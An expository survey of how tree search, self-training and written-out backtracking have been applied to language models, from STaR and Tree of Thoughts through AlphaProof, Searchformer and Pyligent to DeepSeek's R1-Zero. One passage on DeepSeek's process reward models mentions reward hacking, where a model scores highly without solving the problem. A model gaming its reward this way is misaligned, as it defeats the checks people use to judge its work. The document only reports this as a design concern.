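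The result changes if the model can recover from its mistakes. Suppose that at each token, a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and one on the wrong track gets back with probability r. Over a long text, the model will be on the right track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is 91%, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. In the Countdown puzzle, if writing "5 × 7 = 35" leads to a dead end, the whole answer fails under LeCun's formula, but a model that backtracks loses only the tokens it spent on the dead end.

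This doesn't show that real models recover. A model has to notice an error before it can correct it, and GPT-4 was bad at that in Kambhampati's experiments. An error can also lead to more errors. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it may continue as though the queen were gone. If r is close to zero, LeCun's formula is roughly right. How quickly errors accumulate therefore depends on what a model has learned to do after a mistake, which the autoregressive design alone doesn't determine.

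LeCun called auto-regressive language models "doomed" again in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he argued that planning requires a world model, which predicts the state an action will lead to. MuZero used such a model in its search.

### Where the improvement would come from

In late 2023, readers of the forum post about AlphaGo and language models argued over whether a model could improve by judging its own answers. The commenter who had credited AlphaGo's progress to its simulator asked how a language model would improve without such a source of new information. The commenter added that the gains from this kind of training always stopped after two or three rounds. Once a model has learned to produce only the answers it rates highest, it rates them all equally and has no basis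 for choosing among them.

Another reader agreed that the improvement must have a limit, but saw no reason why the limit should be low. For example, a model could take correct reasoning, write a version with a mistake in it, and then practise finding the mistake and recovering. It could judge each recovery by comparing it with the original, and train on the ones that worked. The reader expected this to help as long as recognising a good answer was easier than producing one. Both readers accepted that a language model would have to start from human text, so neither expected an equivalent of AlphaGo Zero that learned from nothing.

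The claim about two or three rounds was too strong as a general rule. STaR kept improving for 16 rounds on addition, and its best GSM8K result without hints took 36 rounds, though its early rounds were short and so are not directly comparable with rounds in other methods. The experiments by Singh and colleagues fit the claim better. Most of the gain on MATH came in the first round, with accuracy reaching 41% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round made the model worse. The model's inability to tell good answers from bad can't be the cause, because an outside check filtered the training data. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, and the researchers suspect overfitting to a small set of problems.

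Training can help even without an outside check, though the sceptical commenter was also right that the source of information matters. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023) describes a 540-billion-parameter model that answered each question many times and trained on the reasoning that led to its most common answer. Its GSM8K score rose from 74.4% to 82.1% without an answer key. If the model's errors are scattered, its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, so agreement can serve as a rough verifier. However, this was only one round of training, which gives little evidence of where the gains would stop.

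The condition that recognising be easier than producing isn't quite the right one. Suppose that a fraction p of a model's answers are right, and that its own check accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The fraction of accepted answers that are right is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

This is higher than p whenever a is greater than b, so the check can make many mistakes as long as it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the rates are equal, training on the accepted answers gains nothing, however many rounds there are.

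GPT-4's results on PlanBench suggest that it could sometimes tell good plans from bad. It assessed 58.6% of plans correctly, which for invalid plans included identifying a fault, but it produced a valid plan for only 34.3% of problems. The tasks differ in how easy it is to guess right, so these figures don't measure the gap exactly, but they are evidence against the claim by Valmeekam and colleagues that language models are no better at verifying plans than at generating them.

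A model that checks its own answers can stop improving after a few rounds of training, even if the check catches some errors. Suppose that 40% of its answers are right, 30% contain errors it notices and 30% contain errors it misses. It keeps the 70% that look right and learns to produce answers in the same proportions, so about 57% of its next answers are right. It misses all the remaining errors, so another round changes nothing. To improve further, the model would have to get better at checking or use an outside verifier.

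An exact verifier prevents undetected errors, but it can't supply a solution when every attempt fails. Singh and colleagues sampled their training data directly from the model, without a search like AlphaGo Zero's to improve on the model's own output, and suggested adding one in future work.

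## Tree search added to language models, 2023 to 2026

STaR and ReST left out the tree search that gave AlphaGo Zero its training targets. From 2023, researchers tried adding it to language models. They first had to decide what counts as a move, because text has no equivalent of placing a stone. If each token is a move, there are tens of thousands of options at each step, and an answer can be hundreds of moves long. Using a sentence or a line of working instead makes the tree much shallower, but there are too many possible next sentences to list. The search also needs a way to score unfinished answers, since an answer key can be used only on finished ones.

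### Tree of Thoughts and its judge

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added tree search to a language model without training it further. Each step in the search is a "thought", a piece of text such as one line of arithmetic. The model proposes several next thoughts and evaluates them, and a separate program decides which branches to continue and when to backtrack.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives an example from the 24 puzzle with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. One solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The first thought in this solution would be 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. The model then rates how likely those three numbers are to make 24. The method clearly beat ordinary chain of thought on this puzzle, on small crosswords and on a creative writing task. But it needs a lot of computation per answer, and the model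 learns nothing from the search that it could use on the next puzzle.

The method also depends on how well the model judges its own thoughts. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write solutions step by step, then ran the same search with three different judges.

| Judge of unfinished solutions | GSM8K | 24 puzzle |
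|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 41.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 2, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2, trained as a value model | 52.5% | 64.8% |

When Llama 2 judged without special training, searching was worse than not searching, much as GPT-4's self-criticism had made its graph colouring worse. To train a judge, Feng and colleagues sampled attempts at the training questions, checked the final answers, and taught a second copy of Llama 2 to predict the outcome from each point in an attempt. Failed attempts are as useful as successful ones for this, as lost games were for AlphaGo Zero's value estimates. The trained judge did far better than GPT-3.5, a much stronger model.

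### Training on what the search finds

Feng and colleagues then used tree search to answer the training questions. They fine-tuned the policy on the paths that reached a right answer and trained the value model on all the paths, including failures. For the policy, this is rejection fine-tuning with tree search producing the attempts. The policy learned to imitate whole successful answers, unlike AlphaGo Zero's policy, which learned to match the move probabilities its search produced at each position.

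After one round of training, the policy's GSM8K accuracy without search rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. Ordinary rejection fine-tuning with 100 samples per question reached 47.5%, a difference of only about five of the 1,300 test questions. With search at test time, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.5%. Updating only the value model gave 53.2% and updating only the policy gave 54.1%, so both updates contributed. One round isn't enough to tell whether further rounds would keep adding gains, as they did in Go.

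Search also looks less impressive once its computation is taken into account. Using about 500 tokens per question to sample several complete answers and weigh them with a trained scorer reached 52.3% on GSM8K, about the same as search. Search helped most on problems where a bad early choice can ruin the rest of the solution. On the 24 puzzle, the best search method solved 71.3%, against 50.6% for sampling with similar computation. In chess endgames, played by a much smaller model, search won 96.9% of games and sampling won 73.8%.

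The search could only choose among steps that the model had proposed. On the 24 puzzle, one version solved 41.6% of problems with up to six options per step and 74.5% with up to 50. A Go program can list every legal move, so it doesn't have this problem.

Later systems changed other parts of the loop. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (2024) introduced AlphaLLM, which addresses the shortage of training problems. AlphaGo Zero could always generate more training data by playing another game, whereas the supply of questions for training a language model is limited. AlphaLLM therefore writes new questions, uses several critics to guide its search for good answers, and trains the language model on the results. The new questions come without known answers, so the quality of the training data depends on the critics.

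rStar-Math, by Guan and colleagues, gave each move a partial check. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a move consists of an explanation in words and Python code that carries it out. A computer runs the code to check the step, and a second model, called a process reward model, judges how good the step is. (Code can run without error and still calculate the wrong thing, so running it isn't enough.) Both models trained on solutions that the search found, starting from a set of 747,000 problems.

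After four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% on MATH, higher than OpenAI's o1-preview. It also solved 53.3% of the problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. But a much larger model helped in the first round, so the final scores reflect what the small model learned from that model as well as what it gained from its own searches.

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained only the judge, without correct answers or rewards. They worked mainly with WebShop, a simulated online shop where a program must buy an item that fits a description. A move is an action on a web page, such as a search or a click. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o proposed the moves, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rated the pages.

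Their method, self-taught lookahead, uses the fact that a position is worth about as much as the best position one move further on. The training target for a page s is

y(s) = γ × the highest V(s′) among the pages s′ one move away

where V is the judge's current rating and γ is a discount for the extra step. The judge learns to write out the best next action, the page it leads to and the reason for that page's rating, and then the number. Learning the reasons mattered. In one comparison, training on the numbers alone raised the success rate from 30% to 34%, and the full text raised it to 42%.

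Fifty practice tasks provided about 1,500 training examples. On 500 new tasks, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 36.6% with GPT-3.5 proposing moves, and from 25.8% to 40.6% with GPT-4o. Using GPT-4o as the judge without training it matched the 40.6%. Another system, trained on the shop's true scores, reached 50.5%, but it also used a larger model.

The judge could improve without rewards because the shop provided new information about which page each action led to. The ratings still came from the model, so any kind of page that it consistently overrated would stay overrated. A second round didn't help on WebShop, which Mendes and Ritter attribute to the difficulty of predicting such a complex site more than one step ahead. The tests also involved very little search, since the program took the highest-rated action on each page and moved on.

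### External and written-out search in chess

Chess makes it easier to measure what search adds, because a model can be tested against opponents of known strength. Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind built a 2.7-billion-parameter model that reads a position as text and writes out the legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning. It has the same design as Google's Gemini models, but it learned only from game data and can't hold a conversation.

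The training data included 3.1 billion chess positions with win estimates from Stockfish, so the model learned from a stronger player's evaluations and not from its own games. Almost none of the positions it reached between moves 20 and 50 of its test games had appeared in training, which means it wasn't simply recalling memorised positions.

For external search, the researchers put the model inside an AlphaZero-style tree search. The model proposed moves, estimated their values and wrote out the position after each one, so the search didn't need a separate program to apply the rules. Even on randomly generated boards unlike those in normal play, the model updated the position correctly 99.6% of the time.

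| Simulations per move | Chess rating (Elo) | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3,088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3,131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 729 seconds |

Stockfish at full strength rated 3,474 in the same tests. These ratings are approximate because they use a scale for blitz chess, and a program that takes 12 minutes per move is too slow for blitz. On the tournament's own scale, which doesn't depend on that conversion, 2,000 simulations added 340 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 88% against the version without search.

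For written-out search, which the researchers call internal search, they fine-tuned the model on data in which 40% of the examples were search trees up to three moves deep, with evaluations from Stockfish. The prompt sets the depth of the tree and the number of options at each position. Larger trees improved play by at most about 60 points.

Written-out search isn't necessarily the weaker method, because it did about as well as external search for the number of positions it examined. The largest tree in the tests was two moves deep with four options at each position, or 21 positions in total, while external search gained only 65 points from 100 simulations. The length of the text limited how far written-out search could go.

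Schultz and colleagues show that a language model can supply everything a tree search needs and can learn to write out a small search itself. They did not train the model on the results of its own searches, so the study covers only the search half of AlphaGo Zero's loop. They note as a limitation that the method needs large amounts of game data and a reliable engine to annotate it.

### AlphaProof

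In formal mathematics, a program can judge the search's results, so a stronger player isn't needed. AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step. The state is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a command that transforms one of them. Lean computes exactly what remains after each move, and when nothing remains, the proof is correct. Because Lean is both an exact simulator and a verifier, AlphaProof can train on the proofs its search finds without anyone marking them.

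AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Even a mistranslated problem is useful for training, because Lean can still check a proof of the translated statement. For the hardest problems, the system generated many variants and trained on those before trying again.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. People had translated the problems into the formal language Lean beforehand, and the computation took days, while contestants have nine hours. Of the systems described here, AlphaProof comes closest to AlphaGo Zero's loop, and it does so by writing proofs in Lean instead of ordinary language.

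### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a similar loop on ordinary text and abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists tree search among its "unsuccessful attempts", and reports that the model later succeeded with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Early in the project, the researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that a search could branch at each one. They then trained both the model and a value model on the resulting questions and answers, and repeated the process.

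They give two reasons for the failure. The first is the number of possible continuations. In Go, with about 250 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 16 million sequences of three moves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 sequences of three tokens, which may not even complete a sentence. Most of these are nonsense that a language model would never write, so the raw count exaggerates the difficulty. A search can also limit the options at each step, but this can badly hurt its results, as it did in the 24 puzzle.

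The second reason is the value model, which guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, explains that this model was hard to train and that the language model could not keep improving through search without a good value model.

Such training takes a lot of computation. If a half-finished solution leads to a right answer half the time, estimating that probability with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 completed attempts from that point. Doing this at each step of a ten-step solution takes about 1,000 attempts, each of which may run to thousands of tokens. A value model can learn from fewer attempts per position by generalising across similar ones, but it can misjudge arguments that look alike and differ in one decisive detail.

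DeepSeek also dropped process reward models, which score intermediate steps and which rStar-Math used. The researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores without solving the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same danger, that a reward model will give high scores to steps that "look correct" but are not, and argues that checking the final answer is enough in mathematics and programming.

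DeepSeek's researchers agree that search can improve a model's answers when a good value model is already available. They struggled to make the model and the search improve each other over many rounds, which is evidence that doing so is difficult but doesn't show that it's impossible. rStar-Math managed four rounds, but it worked only on mathematics, could check its steps by running code, and had a larger model's help at the start.

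### Jang's account of the learning signal

Eric Jang, the researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, gave a more specific explanation in his May 2026 interview with Dwarkesh. AlphaGo Zero's exploration bonus for a move shrinks as the search revisits that move. The bonus therefore depends on the search taking the same move many times. A language model has so many ways to phrase its next thought that it will probably never sample the same one twice.

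Suppose a search runs 100 simulations from the same point and the model writes a different thought each time. Each thought then has one visit, or 1% of the total. These counts don't show which thought is best, and a policy trained on them would learn only to keep writing what it already writes. Feng and colleagues avoided this by fixing the list of options when the search first reached a position, so later simulations had to choose from it. The exploration rule then works, but the search can't find anything outside the list.

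Jang also explained what training loses without search. He imagined two equally good Go policies, A and B, playing 100 games of 300 moves. A wins 51 and B wins 49. A plays as usual in 50 of its wins and happens to find one better move in the other. If the policy is then trained to imitate the moves from these games, only one of the 30,000 moves teaches it something new, because it would have played the rest anyway.

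The training program can't identify the useful move because it can't separate wins due to better play from wins due to luck. Two equal players will often finish a match at 51–49. It takes about 10,000 games to distinguish a true win rate of 51% from 50% by two standard errors, and even then the result shows that the player improved but not which move was responsible. Jang accepts that this kind of learning can work with millions of games, especially if the program subtracts an estimate of average performance so that ordinary moves have less effect.

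Search like AlphaGo Zero's gives each of the 30,000 moves its own label, even in lost games. A language model trained only on whether its final answer was right gets no labels for its individual steps.

The labels are only as good as the value estimates behind them, as Jang points out with an example from self-play. If the programs always resign early, their training data will contain few finished games, and the value network can lose its ability to evaluate late positions. Its errors spread up the tree, and the search may recommend worse moves than the policy would alone. Jang suggests playing some games, perhaps 10%, to the end. The equivalent for a language model would be to complete many unfinished arguments and check the answers, which would take a lot of computation, as it did for DeepSeek.

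Jang does not think these problems rule out search for language models. He expects researchers to return to the idea of looking ahead along several lines of thought, perhaps with a different exploration rule from AlphaGo's. He considers mathematics better suited to search than, for example, a business negotiation, because a mathematician can go back and see which paths look promising.

Some researchers had already returned to tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses it within the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so that training explores solutions more systematically. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size at the time, and used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. The paper concludes that broader exploration can help more than longer training. Because the experiment used a small model and only mathematics problems, it is unclear whether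 the same approach would have worked in DeepSeek's attempt, which involved a much larger model and more general reasoning.

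## Training on written search that includes dead ends, 2024 to 2026

Tree of Thoughts and its successors used a program outside the language model to run the search. From 2024, researchers also trained models to write out searches, including the dead ends.

Ordinary training text rarely includes failed attempts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, give the example of proving that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². Comparing the sizes of the numbers rules out the case where c is the largest, but not the case where it is the smallest. Checking whether each side is odd or even also fails, because a and b could both be odd. Dividing by 3 works, since 6c² leaves no remainder and a² + b² leaves 1 or 2 unless a and b are both multiples of 3, which would make c a multiple of 3 too. A textbook would print only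 the last attempt, so a model trained on textbooks would not see how to recover from the first two.

### Stream of Search

Gandhi and colleagues tested the idea on four-number Countdown. They wrote 12 simple search programs. Two go depth-first, and the other ten go level by level, keeping only the best one to five states at each level. Half of the programs judge states by the sum estimate described earlier, and half by how close the sum of the remaining numbers is to one of the target's factors. The researchers ran the programs on 500,000 puzzles and recorded each run as text, listing the available numbers, each operation tried and each return to an earlier state. Only 57% of these runs reached the target, and the researchers kept the failed runs in the training data.

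The researchers then trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the search records, including their wrong turns. They trained a second model of the same size for the same number of steps on ideal solutions to the same puzzles, with no wrong turns. The search model solved 51.27% of new puzzles and the ideal-solution model solved 25.73%, although the search model had seen only 285,000 correct solutions and the other had seen 500,000.

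However, the search model wrote much longer answers. Its successful answers visited 75 states on average, whereas the ideal-solution model wrote three operations and stopped. The result shows that a model can learn to make good use of a longer answer, but not that searching beats giving the ideal-solution model many attempts, which Qin and colleagues later tested.

The states the search model visited overlapped most with those of depth-first search using the sum estimate, but only moderately, so the model was not simply copying one of its teachers. It also had to do its own arithmetic, which was built into the programs, and it made about two arithmetic mistakes per search. In Nwadike and colleagues' Countdown variant, the model's searches also contained wrong sums, as well as inconsistent states, even though its training loss looked healthy. They therefore added an earlier training phase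 on random searches that were arithmetically valid but did not have to reach the target.

### Improving on the teachers

Gandhi and colleagues next trained the model on its own searches in two ways. With STaR, the model generated 100,000 successful searches, and the researchers fine-tuned the original search model on them. STaR discards failed searches, but the successful ones still contain dead ends. The model stopped improving after three rounds, at 55.6%. With reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches, it reached 56.5%. Both versions also found solutions sooner, after about 65 states instead of 75. Part of the gain came from fewer arithmetic mistakes, which reinforcement learning cut from 2.2 to 0.7 per search.

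The paper also reports that the improved models solved 36% of "previously unsolved" problems. Each training puzzle had been given to only one of the 12 programs and counted as unsolved if that program failed, so any of the other 11 might have solved it. A model that solves half of all new puzzles should solve many of these too. On a harder test of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve, the models solved about 4%. But the programs they learned from were weak, since a program that tries all 1,152 sequences solves every four-number puzzle that has a solution.

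One objection to this experiment is that the model learned search from the 12 programs rather than discovering it. Imitation accounts for 51 points of the final score and self-training for about five. AlphaGo Zero's search procedure was also hand-written, but its self-play started from random moves and produced nearly all of its skill.

There are some signs that self-training changed how the Countdown models searched. They visited more of the states that the factor-based estimate favours, and the reinforcement-trained model resembled the 12 programs less than before. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that this model may have found new strategies. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 review of such work, concluded that writing out a search can make it much more efficient, but found only weak evidence that models discover methods for problems they could not solve before.

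### Searchformer's shorter searches

In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta (2024) generated training data with a better search algorithm, A*, which is a standard way to find shortest paths. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest total of distance so far and estimated distance to the goal. The researchers recorded every change to this list as text and trained small networks on the records. The networks had the same general design as language models, but their vocabulary covered only the puzzles.

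The first puzzles were mazes. The networks reproduced A*'s record, thousands of tokens long, without a single wrong token on more than 90% of new mazes. By LeCun's formula, a 90% chance of getting 2,000 tokens right implies an error rate of about 1 in 19,000 per token, far below the rates that make his argument alarming. But copying an algorithm is an easy case, because each token follows strictly from the ones before it.

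The self-training used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can create a dead end. For each training puzzle, the model wrote 32 searches. The researchers replaced the original record with the shortest of these if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting records, repeated this twice, and called the final model Searchformer.

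Before self-training, the 45-million-parameter model found optimal plans for 90.8% of 200 new puzzles. One round raised this to 93.5%, and two more raised it only to 93.7%. A model 17 times larger, trained only on solutions, reached 92.2%. The searches got shorter every round, and by the last they took 26.8% fewer steps than A*'s.

Searchformer is closer to AlphaGo Zero than Stream of Search is, because it improved a search by training on its own best results. Its teacher, A*, broke ties at random, so some searches were short by luck. Training on the shortest ones probably taught the model to recognise which choices tend to shorten a search. Taking fewer steps doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because a step of A* takes a computer a few simple operations, while Searchformer runs its whole network for every token of every step.

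### Known solutions as landmarks

A model trained only on its successful searches learns nothing from puzzles it always fails. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (Moon, Park and Song, 2025) introduces Guided-ReST, a method that uses a known solution to turn a failed search into a successful one.

Suppose the numbers are 84, 2, 14 and 15, the target is 26, and the known solution is 84 − 2 × (14 + 15). The model tries 84 / 14 = 6, abandons it, then tries 15 − 14 = 1 and fails again. A program picks one of these first moves at random. If it picks the second, it replaces that move with the correct one, 14 + 15 = 29, and deletes everything after it. The model then continues searching from 84, 2 and 29. If it fails again, the program inserts the next correct step in the same way. The model then trains on the finished text, which contains its own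 dead ends followed by a solution.

It would be simpler to put the correct steps at the start. In an earlier version of this research, *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) found that the model completed 73% of training puzzles when given the first correct step and 92% when given the first two. But the model was unlikely to write such direct solutions, and the researchers feared that training on them would damage its ability to search. Leaving the model's own failures in front of each landmark makes the text more like what the model already writes.

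They compared the methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model first trained on Stream of Search records. The table gives the share of Countdown puzzles solved in at least one of k searches.

| | One search | 8 searches | 32 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of Search | 55.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| ReST, using its own successes | 62.3% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| Guided-ReST | 62.7% | 90.8% | 96.8% |

Ordinary ReST made the model more likely to succeed on its first search, but with 32 searches it solved no more puzzles than before. Guided-ReST did no better on the first search but solved far more puzzles with 32. The extra information came from the known solutions, so the gain did not come from the model's failures alone. How the model receives that information also matters. In the earlier version, giving extra reward whenever the model reached a correct intermediate step improved on ordinary reinforcement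 learning by less than one percentage point, while first training on the landmark searches improved on it by seven to ten.

The gains were smaller on programming problems, where the model writes a whole program and tries to repair it if it fails. On one set of contest problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.4% within 32 tries after ReST and 33.9% after Guided-ReST.

### Artificial mistakes and real ones

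Researchers can also create mistakes with little effort by inserting them into correct solutions, as one reader in the 2023 debate over self-improvement had proposed in similar form. In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025), Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues introduced self-backtracking, which trains a Countdown model on artificial errors and an explicit backtrack command, then runs it with a tree-search program. Wu, Kapur and colleagues object in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) that this mostly teaches the model to follow depth-first search, not to correct its own errors.

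They ran a more direct test with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The training program did not reward the model for predicting the wrong steps, which addresses the worry that it would learn to make them.

The models learned to correct the artificial mistakes but usually missed real ones. On Sudoku, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of errors that a model with ordinary fine-tuning had made. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication, while on Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

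The inserted errors were realistic. In multiplication, a set of 10,000 artificial errors generated for a given step included at least 95% of the real errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that artificial and real errors differ in when they occur. A random error in an easy sum is easy to detect, but a model makes its own errors where it has trouble distinguishing the wrong answer from the right one. Qwen2.5 sometimes flagged a mistake in multiplication and then repeated the same wrong step. If Wu and colleagues are right, a model needs to train on its own failures.

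### The Diligent Learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had already set out a theory of how such practice could work. They call a partial solution incorrect if it is a dead end, and correct otherwise. Their Diligent Learner is a model that searches depth-first in its own reasoning. They assume a validator that can reliably judge a finished solution, and prove that the model can learn efficiently if two further conditions hold:

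- from any correct partial solution, it can learn to write a correct next step with at least some fixed probability γ;
- from a long enough incorrect one, it can learn to return to the last point that was still correct.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and a solution takes ten steps. A single attempt without backtracking succeeds with probability 0.2^10, or about once in 10 million attempts. A model that always returns to the right point needs five tries per step on average, or 50 in all. About 40 of those tries are wrong, so if the model follows each wrong branch for 20 steps before giving up, it writes about 800 wasted steps. As before, backtracking avoids the exponential decline in LeCun's formula, but this estimate also counts the steps spent on recovery.

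The model has to return to the right place. Going back too little leaves it in a branch that cannot succeed, and going back too far discards good steps. Under the theory, the model can go back too little some of the time, but it must rarely go back too far.

The theory also explains how ordinary fine-tuning can look successful and still fail. For example, the first step of a problem may be so hard that the model can only guess it, with a 50% chance of being right, while each later step is a simple update of the one before. During training, the model always sees the correct earlier steps, so it learns the later ones almost perfectly. When it works alone, it carries any wrong first step through to the end, so half of its answers are wrong. A model that could recognise the failure and return to the first step would guess again.

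It is unclear whether γ stays fixed. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio measured it in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (2026), using logic problems that become harder with each step. For small models, γ fell faster and faster as the problems got deeper, but it fell less for frontier models. The second condition seems no easier to meet, since the models in Wu's experiment noticed few of their own errors.

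### Pyligent: a lesson from each failed branch

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, turned the theory into a training method called Pyligent. It works like this:

1. The researchers fine-tune the model on reference solutions, divided into steps.
2. The model starts from a point near the end of a reference solution and writes several continuations. An exact verifier checks each one.
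3. When a branch fails, a program turns it into a training example. The input is the failed branch, and the desired output is a command to return to the last good point, with the reason for the failure.
4. The program makes a second example that starts from the good point with a short note about the failed branch. The desired output is a correct next step, so that the model learns not to repeat the mistake.
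5. The researchers fine-tune the model on all these examples and repeat the process from an earlier point, until the model has to solve the whole problem.

When the trained model writes the return command, an outside program deletes the failed branch and leaves the short note in its place. The model decides when to give up and where to go back to, but it relies on the program to carry out the return.

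| Task | Qwen3 model size | Reference solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs | 0.6 billion | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4, mixed difficulty | 4 billion | 65% | 82% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4, hardest level | 4 billion | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 4 billion | 29.4% | 50.4% |

In the hidden-graph task, the model must find a route through a network but is shown only the exits from its current point, so it can't detect a dead end until it reaches one. Pyligent gained 72.7 percentage points on this task from only 300 training problems. The gain is large partly because the task almost requires backtracking, which reference solutions never demonstrate. Still, the model had to learn where to return to, and 48% of its returns went to exactly the right point.

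For Blocksworld, the paper's abstract gives a gain of 13 points, but its results table shows 21, and a count of which puzzles each model solved agrees with the table. Most of that gain did not come from backtracking. Pyligent solved about 690 puzzles that the other model failed, and it backtracked in only a little over a tenth of them. In the rest, it simply chose better steps the first time. Blocksworld may be a poor test of recovery in any case, because every legal move can be undone by another legal move, so a partial plan is never truly dead. (Backtracking did matter more for longer plans. At 28 actions, about half of the successes involved it, but there were few successes.)

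Learning to backtrack well was also easier than learning to solve the puzzle afterwards. With longer training on failed branches, the Sudoku models backtracked more accurately but usually solved fewer puzzles.

Pyligent comes closer than the other methods here to learning from the model's own failures, but it needs an exact verifier and reference solutions, which provide the good starting points and correct continuations. Few tasks outside puzzles, formal mathematics and programming offer both. Beresnev and colleagues say the method may not transfer to open-ended text, where checking is weaker or comes late. *ASTRO* (2025), from Meta, converts records of tree search into ordinary-language reasoning with reflection and backtracking, and trains models on the result.

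### Backtracking against fresh attempts

Every dead end in a written search takes up space, because the model can't erase it. Lehnert and colleagues warn that records of A* searches can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Moon and colleagues point out that the computation a model needs grows with the square of the length of its text. In their experiments, searches with many failures before a landmark often ran out of space before reaching the solution.

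A model can instead make many independent attempts without backtracking. Qin and colleagues compared the two methods using equal amounts of compute, with one model trained on depth-first searches and another on direct solutions. Independent attempts did better on Countdown, while backtracking did better on Sudoku. The researchers say backtracking can do worse because training on fixed search records may limit a model to a poor search strategy, and because training it to write every step may discourage it from working things out without writing them down.

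The earlier puzzle, making 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, shows why search and independent attempts perform similarly on Countdown. Random independent attempts take 384 moves on average (128 attempts of three moves each). A depth-first search that tries options in random order and never repeats one takes about 265 moves, because it reuses early moves. But it also has to write about 207 returns to earlier positions, and if each takes as much text as a move, the total is 472. Most of this effort goes on first moves that can't lead to 24, because the search tries all 48 ways of continuing each one. If it could recognise such first moves at once, the total would fall to about 44.

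Independent attempts also become less practical as solutions get longer. If each step has a 20% chance of being correct, a three-step problem takes 125 attempts on average, which is feasible, but a ten-step problem takes nearly 10 million. Sudoku requires many correct entries in a row, so starting over wastes much more work than in Countdown. Backtracking is therefore most useful when solutions are long and the model can detect a failed branch early. When solutions are short and dead ends are hard to recognise, fresh attempts can be a better use of the same computation, provided that a verifier can identify the right answer.

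## Reinforcement learning and the appearance of backtracking, 2024 to 2026

In the experiments on written-out search, the models first learned from examples of dead ends and backtracking that researchers had prepared. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, suggested that such examples might be unnecessary. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, and both write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they check steps, abandon approaches and start again. OpenAI published little about its method. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1*, which later appeared in *Nature*, and reported that one version of the model had developed these behaviors from rewards for the final answer, without being shown examples of them.

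### R1-Zero

DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and they suspected that training the model to imitate such solutions would limit what it explored. In a short prompt, they told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

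A program then gave one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags. It compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran the model's code on test cases. Nothing scored the reasoning itself, and no search program guided it after the attempt at tree search failed.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, that came to about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536, but was scored only once.

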